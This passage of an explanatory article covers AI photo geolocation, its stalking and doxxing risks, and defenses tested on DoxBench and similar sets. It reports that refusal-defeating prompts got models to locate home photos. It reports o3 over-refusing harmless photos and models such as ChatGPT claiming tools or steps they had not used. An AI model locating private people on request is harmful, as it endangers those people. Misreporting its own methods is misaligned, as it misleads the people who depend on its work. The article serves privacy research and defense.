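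Each side had an advantage in this comparison. GeoGuessr players could look around and move through the scene, while the models saw one still picture. But the players had to identify Street View locations, which are often unremarkable roads, while the models were given photos from Flickr, where people tend to photograph interesting things. Nobody knows how well the players would have done on Anthropic's photos.

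PIGEON, a specialized model, had a median error of 44 km on Street View images in 2023. By Anthropic's measure, that was already better than the best players, so "superhuman" is weaker evidence of recent progress than it seems.

GeoRC, the study in which expert players wrote down their reasoning, offers a closer comparison because people and models worked from the same collection of scenes. On a shared set of 150 scenes, the three experts named the right country 97%, 97% and 90% of the time. On all 500 scenes, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 91% of the time and GPT-5 88%. Talreja and colleagues conclude that the best human players were still slightly ahead. However, the experts sometimes had a compass and could use clues specific to Street View, such as the appearance of the camera car, that would not help with a holiday photo. The study did not include Anthropic's Mythos models.

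Current evidence suggests that the best models are far better than ordinary people at finding the right region and comparable to expert players, but it does not show that they beat the experts on the same photos. We also cannot infer much from a median error of 37 km or 151 km about who would be better at finding a particular house.

### Photos that had never been online

Investigators often need the exact spot where a photo was taken, and they can spend hours comparing the photo with maps and satellite images to find it. Bellingcat, an organization known for this kind of work, responded to Anthropic's claim with its own test. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested two specialized geolocation systems and models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on 52 photos that had never been online. They asked for one pair of coordinates per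 photo.

In Postma and Ramalho's 2026 test, several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos within 1 km, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, but no model came close to finding the exact spot every time. According to a reprint by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, an OpenAI model led Bellingcat's June 2025 round and Google's AI Mode led the August round, in which GPT-5 Pro did no better than the older o4-mini-high on five of the hardest photos. Postma and Ramalho found the 2026 models markedly better, but they had also chosen harder photos, so the improvement can't be reduced to a single figure.

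The models were scored in two ways. GeoGuessr's scoring system gives almost the same points for an error of 500 m as for one of 5 km, so it mainly measures whether a model can find the general area. The second score is logarithmic, so it gives as much credit for reducing an error from 5 km to 500 m as for reducing it from 500 km to 50 km. The second score would matter more to an investigator who must identify the right building.

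These results and GPT-4V's 24% within 1 km come from very different photos, so comparing them doesn't show that little has changed since 2024. GPT-4V was tested on a public set with some famous landmarks, while the 2026 models were tested on unpublished pictures that Bellingcat chose partly for their difficulty.

A still smaller test shows how much the results can depend on the photos and the scoring. For *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) collected ten photos, each from a different country, from colleagues' phones and removed the GPS coordinates. The free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-6, placed six within 1 km and had a median error of 0.39 km. The median error was 259 km for the free version of Gemini and 420 km for DeepSeek's model.

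Ten photos are too few to rank the models. If ChatGPT had missed by more than 25 km on two of the six photos it placed closely, its median error would have risen from 0.39 km to more than 13 km. The fact-checkers ran the test only once and warn that chance may have affected the results. They also used GeoGuessr's scoring system, which ranked ChatGPT behind two services that were less precise on most photos but more consistent across all ten.

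ChatGPT could search the web, which may partly explain its precision. For a seaside photo from Chile, it noticed a pier and found a government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade and boathouses in a particular bay. Gemini began with the lens-shaped clouds, which tend to form when moist air flows over mountains. A search can narrow a vague guess to an exact place, but if the guess is wrong, it can also find plausible evidence for the wrong place.

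Photos that people found easy to place were not always easy for the models. The fact-checkers rated a Los Angeles street scene, with a clear bus stop sign and a landmark building, as the simplest of the ten photos, but Gemini placed it in Japan. All six systems came within 1 km on a photo from Spain that the team had rated as moderately difficult. People therefore can't rely on how recognizable a place looks to them when deciding which photos are safe to post.

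### Are the models' reasons sound?

An investigator could use a model's reasons to check its answer if those reasons were reliable. In GeoRC, more accurate models did not always give better explanations. Gemini 3 Pro named the right country for 90% of the scenes and GPT-4.1 for 78%, but GPT-4.1's explanations were slightly closer to the experts'.

The overall scores don't show what the better models get wrong. Gemini 3 Pro's main weakness, for example, was leaving out useful clues. Talreja and colleagues measured how well each point in a model's explanation matched something in an expert's, and how much of the expert's reasoning the model covered. Gemini 3 Pro scored 52 out of 100 on the first measure, close to the 55 that experts averaged against one another, but 38 on the second, compared with the experts' 65.

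Small open-weight models, by contrast, often listed details that were true of the picture but useless for locating it, such as a blue sky or a well-maintained road. Some also named tools they did not have. The Paper's fact-checkers saw something similar with ChatGPT, a much newer model, which replied after their test that it had not actually matched a photo against the 3D terrain in Google Earth.

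A sound explanation can get a low GeoRC score if it uses none of the expert's clues. The scores also contain errors, because a small language model assigned them, and they differed from human graders' scores by about 12 points on average. These errors partly cancel out over 800 comparisons, so the gap between the experts and the best models is probably real, but the score for any single explanation is only approximate.

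## What does this mean for doxxing and stalking, and what can limit it?

In 2023, an AI research engineer named Daniel Heinen posted a link on Reddit to GeoSpy, a tool that estimates where a photo was taken. *AI-enabled geolocation* (Silverman, 2025) describes it as a side project that Heinen built with his twin brothers. GeoSpy is a specialized system rather than a general chatbot, but its history is the clearest evidence of who wants to know where strangers' photos were taken.

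For months, anyone could use the tool. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported in *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use to Geolocate* that some people had asked for help stalking specific women. Heinen pushed back aggressively. In January 2025, after 404 Media contacted him, his company, Graylark Technologies, closed the tool to the public.

Graylark then focused on selling to the police. 404 Media reported in *Cops Are Buying 'GeoSpy', an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* that internal emails showed the Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office had bought access, the first confirmed purchases by police forces.

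By October 2026, Graylark had renamed the tool Raven and added a way to identify homes from indoor photos. In one demonstration, Heinen searched a region using a picture of a washing machine and dryer. According to TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026), the results quoted listings on Airbnb and Vrbo, two short-term rental sites, and another demonstration seemed to use photos from Zillow, a property marketplace. Raven can match a room to a listing even when the two photos differ, a match that an ordinary reverse image search may miss.

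Raven seems to identify only certain homes this way, presumably those with interior photos online, and TechSpot gives no success rate. According to *Cops Can Use AI to Pinpoint Your Home with Just One Photo* (Cox, 2026), the claim that Raven can pinpoint a specific house comes from its makers. Raven is sold only to businesses and governments, which keeps out most would-be stalkers, but not all. TechSpot notes that dozens of American police officers have been accused of using license-plate readers to stalk women.

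### The ChatGPT trend of April 2025

Three months after GeoSpy closed to the public, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. ChatGPT users began uploading selfies, restaurant menus and other photos and telling the model to imagine it was playing GeoGuessr. TechSpot (2025) warned that this could help someone dox a stranger. But the ability wasn't new. When TechCrunch compared o3 with the older GPT-4o, GPT-4o gave the same answers more often than not, and took less time.

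In *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo*, the photography site PetaPixel tested ChatGPT on eight of its own pictures and counted five answers as correct. The count seems to include a photo from Athens that ChatGPT placed about a mile from the right spot, but not one from Prague that it placed 12 minutes' walk away. ChatGPT also recognized Istanbul from a snowy view of apartment buildings, but confidently named the wrong district.

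OpenAI responded that visual reasoning could help with accessibility, research and emergency response. It said it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images, and monitored for abuse. Refusal training depends on the model recognizing a request as sensitive, and o3 answered location questions about most of the photos in DoxBench, many of which showed homes. Preventing the model from identifying people does little against stalking, because a stalker usually knows who the victim is and wants to know where they are.

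### How a rough guess can help a stalker

Correctly guessing the city is rarely enough to find someone, but it makes every other clue more useful. Suppose a photo narrows a search to a city with 200,000 homes. If other photos show a view that one home in 20 has and a type of balcony that one in 50 has, about 200 homes remain, assuming the two features are independent. Someone who already knows where the person works or which gym they use could narrow the list further.

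Errors also accumulate. If each of those three inferences is right 80% of the time, the correct home is among the remaining 200 only about half the time. A stalker who trusts a confident wrong answer may turn up at a stranger's door and put that person in danger.

Several pictures together can reveal more than any one of them alone. Luo and colleagues gave o3 two frames from a video of a home, filmed from a fixed position, and it named the exact address, which it had not done from either frame alone. This is a single case, but most accuracy figures for geolocation come from tests with one photo at a time, and many people have posted hundreds of photos.

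The risk of revealing a location also depends on when the photo was taken. Luo and colleagues distinguish the temporary risk of showing someone in a public place from the persistent risk of showing their home. A café selfie posted an hour after it was taken may be of little use to a stalker unless the person goes there every morning, but a photo of their front door can still be dangerous years later.

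Stalkers could locate people from their photos before AI. In 2019, a man used reflections in the Japanese singer Ena Matsuoka's eyes, visible in selfies she had posted, to work out where she lived, and he assaulted her. Luo and colleagues based DoxBench's 46 reflection photos on her case. o3, the most accurate model on these photos, named the right census block for only two of them, so in 2025 a model could not reliably locate someone from reflections as Matsuoka's stalker had.

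AI reduces the skill, time and money that a search requires. Professional investigators can take years to learn how to work out where a photo was taken, while anyone can upload one to a chatbot. This probably matters less for a fixated stalker who would spend weeks searching for one person than for someone who acts on impulse, or who wants to check thousands of strangers' photos and pursue whoever is easiest to find.

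### Is there evidence of harm?

The requests 404 Media documented are good evidence that people want to use these tools for stalking, and the tests on DoxBench and other photos show that the tools sometimes work. But neither confirms that a stalker has found a victim with a vision-language model, and coverage of the o3 trend described doxxing as a risk, not as something that had happened. The harm in Matsuoka's case is documented, but it did not involve such a model.

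The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence of safety. A victim may never learn how a stalker found them, and police have little reason to ask which software was involved if they already have a suspect. Someone running an open-weight model on their own computer would also leave no record with its developer.

### Legitimate uses and the law

A complete ban on geolocation would prevent some valuable work. Heinen says Raven can help investigators of human trafficking, since traffickers sometimes use short-term rentals and a photo of an unknown room may be the only lead. Journalists use geolocation to verify pictures of wars and disasters. People may also want to know where an old family photo was taken.

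In *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026), written as part of a project with three universities, the campaign group Privacy International accepts that geolocation may help with investigative journalism and robotics, but warns of covert surveillance, doxxing, discriminatory policing and threats aimed at women. Some harms do not require anyone to be found. People may avoid a protest if they think a photo could reveal that they were there, and companies could make money from locations their users never chose to share.

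Existing privacy laws cover some location information. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) counts a postal address as personal information and treats "precise geolocation" as sensitive. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists location data as information that can identify a person. However, the CCPA's definition of precise geolocation covers data derived from a device, and it is unclear whether a model's guess from a picture qualifies.

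These laws also apply mainly to organizations. The CCPA regulates businesses, and the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, although publishing someone's address online would probably fall outside that exemption. A lone stalker is more likely to face charges under stalking or harassment laws, which usually apply only after the harm has begun. The model developer's obligations to the victim are less clear. Privacy International finds gaps in accountability and calls for harmonized approaches to assessing and reducing the risks.

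### Removing metadata and refusing requests

Removing a photo's metadata hides any stored GPS coordinates and has almost no downside, except for people who want to share their location. Many platforms now remove it automatically, but this does not change what a model can infer from the picture itself.

Refusals work best against casual users, much as they did with GPT-4V in 2024. In DoxBench, Claude Opus 4 gave a usable answer for only 24% of photos, and 16% when it reasoned step by step first. But with a different prompt, it answered for 94% of the photos it had skipped. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with prompts designed to defeat refusals. GPT-5 answered for 91% of DoxBench's photos of people at homes, and Claude Opus 4.5 for 83%.

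Refusals offer no dependable protection against open-weight models. Llama 4 Maverick gave answers for most of the DoxBench photos, and even if a developer trains an open-weight model to refuse, users can modify it. Developers also can't monitor for misuse of a model that runs on someone else's computer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted on its own service, including surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents.

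### The five defenses tested on DoxBench

Luo and colleagues tested five other defenses. The first, Llama Guard 4, is a model from Meta that checks whether requests to other models are safe. It labeled every photo and location request as safe, so it provided no protection.

The second was an instruction telling the model to refuse location requests for sensitive photos. The table shows the percentage of photos each model answered before and after the researchers added it.

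| | Harmless photos | Person in public | Home | Person at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 100 → 32 | 92 → 8 | 100 → 2 | 88 → 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 → 98 | 96 → 78 | 98 → 78 | 100 → 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 → 82 | 88 → 62 | 68 → 4 | 70 → 10 |

o3 became very safe but refused two-thirds of the harmless photos. Luo and colleagues call GPT-4.1 more balanced, but it still answered more than half of the riskiest requests. Gemini arguably made the best trade, since it blocked most photos of homes and still answered 82% of the harmless ones. The instruction works only where a developer or service adds it, so it wouldn't stop someone running an open-weight model.

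The other three defenses change the photo itself, so they could in principle work against any model. Blurring the revealing details by hand cut the share of guesses within 564 m from 47% to 7% for o3 and from 50% to 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaged over three models, the share fell by more than two-thirds, from 37% to 11%, although Luo and colleagues describe the method's effectiveness as limited. The larger problem is that people have to know which details to blur, and they lose part of the picture.

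Random noise was less dependable. A moderate level led o3 to misread "Edgewood" on a street sign as "Englewood", which made its guess less accurate. With more noise, the guesses sometimes improved again because o3 stopped relying on the text and used other clues. It could still locate a distinctive rock formation at the highest noise level, which badly degraded the photo.

The last method, adversarial noise, makes small changes to a picture, calculated to mislead a model. With this method, no guesses fell within 564 m of the true location, but the researchers tried it on only five photos. The models also failed at ordinary tasks on those photos, such as reading a road sign or counting flowerpots. People who rely on an AI model to describe pictures, such as blind people, would lose that help.

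### Can a model judge how much to reveal?

A model could also vary how precisely it gives a location depending on the photo. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) draws on contextual integrity, the idea that whether sharing information is acceptable depends on the setting it came from. The study's baseline instruction tells a model to withhold the location if the picture shows a child, a private setting or clues that someone probably shared by accident. It allows a country or city for moderately sensitive pictures, and an exact place only when a public location, such as a landmark, is clearly the subject.

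This would preserve more useful answers than a blanket refusal, but the results for DoxBench's instruction suggest that models would apply it unevenly. The model also can't determine who is asking. Identifying the café in a photo of a woman standing outside it is harmless if she wants to remember its name, but dangerous if her former partner uploaded the photo to find her. Like other refusals, the policy would restrict only people who use a model that follows it.

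### Altering photos before posting them

More recent methods try to mislead the models without spoiling the picture for people. *GeoShield* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses one model to describe a photo without mentioning anything geographical, then adjusts the pixels so that the photo's embedding moves closer to that description and away from features that reveal the location. No color value changes by more than 8 on a scale of 255. On Street View images, this cut the share of GPT-4.1's guesses within 1 km of the true location from 9.1% to 1.4%. The effect was smaller on Gemini 2.5, from 8.7% to 4.7%.

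Wang and colleagues alter photos with a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise in steps. They adjust the picture during those steps, using GeoCLIP to find changes that shift its apparent location. The table compares the two methods by the share of guesses within 1 km of the true location, using DoxBench's photos of people at homes.

| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
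|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 16.8% | 19.1% | 19.4% | 18.2% |
| GeoShield | 10.8% | 10.0% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion editing | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

GeoShield did much worse here than in its original test. Its effect shrank even on GPT-4.1, from an 85% reduction to a 36% reduction, so newer models can't be the whole explanation. The photos were also different, and a method that works on Street View scenes may not work on high-resolution pictures of homes.

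Diffusion editing hid the street where a photo was taken much better than the city. GPT-5 still placed a third of the edited photos within 25 km of their true location, down from 59%. Three expert raters found the edited photos very natural, but editing each one took about two minutes on a powerful graphics card. The protection weakened when the researchers ran the photos through software that removes such changes. On a smaller set of photos, this raised the share that Claude Opus 4.5 placed within 1 km from zero to 13%, compared with 20% for unprotected photos put through the same software.

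Two separate methods, both called GeoCloak, edit the location clues in a photo. *GeoCloak* by Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) has o3 choose a revealing detail. An image editor then makes three versions of the photo, one with the detail removed, one with it replaced, and one with a misleading detail added. The system keeps the version that moves o3's location guess furthest.

Adding a misleading detail to a photo hid its location much better than removing a revealing one. o3 named the right city for 29% of the original photos, 22% of those with the detail removed, and 13% of those with a misleading detail added. Choosing whichever of the three versions best hid each photo's location reduced the share to 9%. In one example, covering a luxury shop in Columbus, Ohio, made no difference because o3 found the city from other clues, but adding a plaque to the Cuban writer José Martí moved its guess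 to Florida.

The edits also reduced the accuracy of models that weren't used to choose them, including open-weight ones. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy at naming the city fell from 17% to 3%. Twenty volunteers judged 85% of the edited photos to be natural, compared with 98% of the originals.

The other *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) edits a photo over up to 20 rounds. In each round, one model lists the clues and guesses the location, and another edits signs or objects and adds pixel changes if necessary. The system stops when the guess is wrong and the picture still looks enough like the original. Across 11 combinations of model and method, it cut the share of correct city guesses from 41% to 10%, compared with 20% for GeoShield. Raters scored the quality of its pictures at 4.43 out of 5, and GeoShield's at 2.53.

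This version of GeoCloak costs about $0.32 and takes about eight minutes per photo, so few people would use it on every photo they post. The user must also give the system the photo's true location, which means trusting another company with the information they want to hide unless they run the system on their own hardware. Both versions put false details into a photo, which could mislead friends or make the photo worthless as evidence.

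Wu and colleagues made the edits with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the edits also reduced how often the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro named the right city, from 51% of photos to 14%. Their main tests did not include the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. People can't update the protection on a photo that someone else has already saved, so the edits also have to work against models released years from now. None of these methods protects the unedited photos that people have already posted, or the ones their friends post of them.
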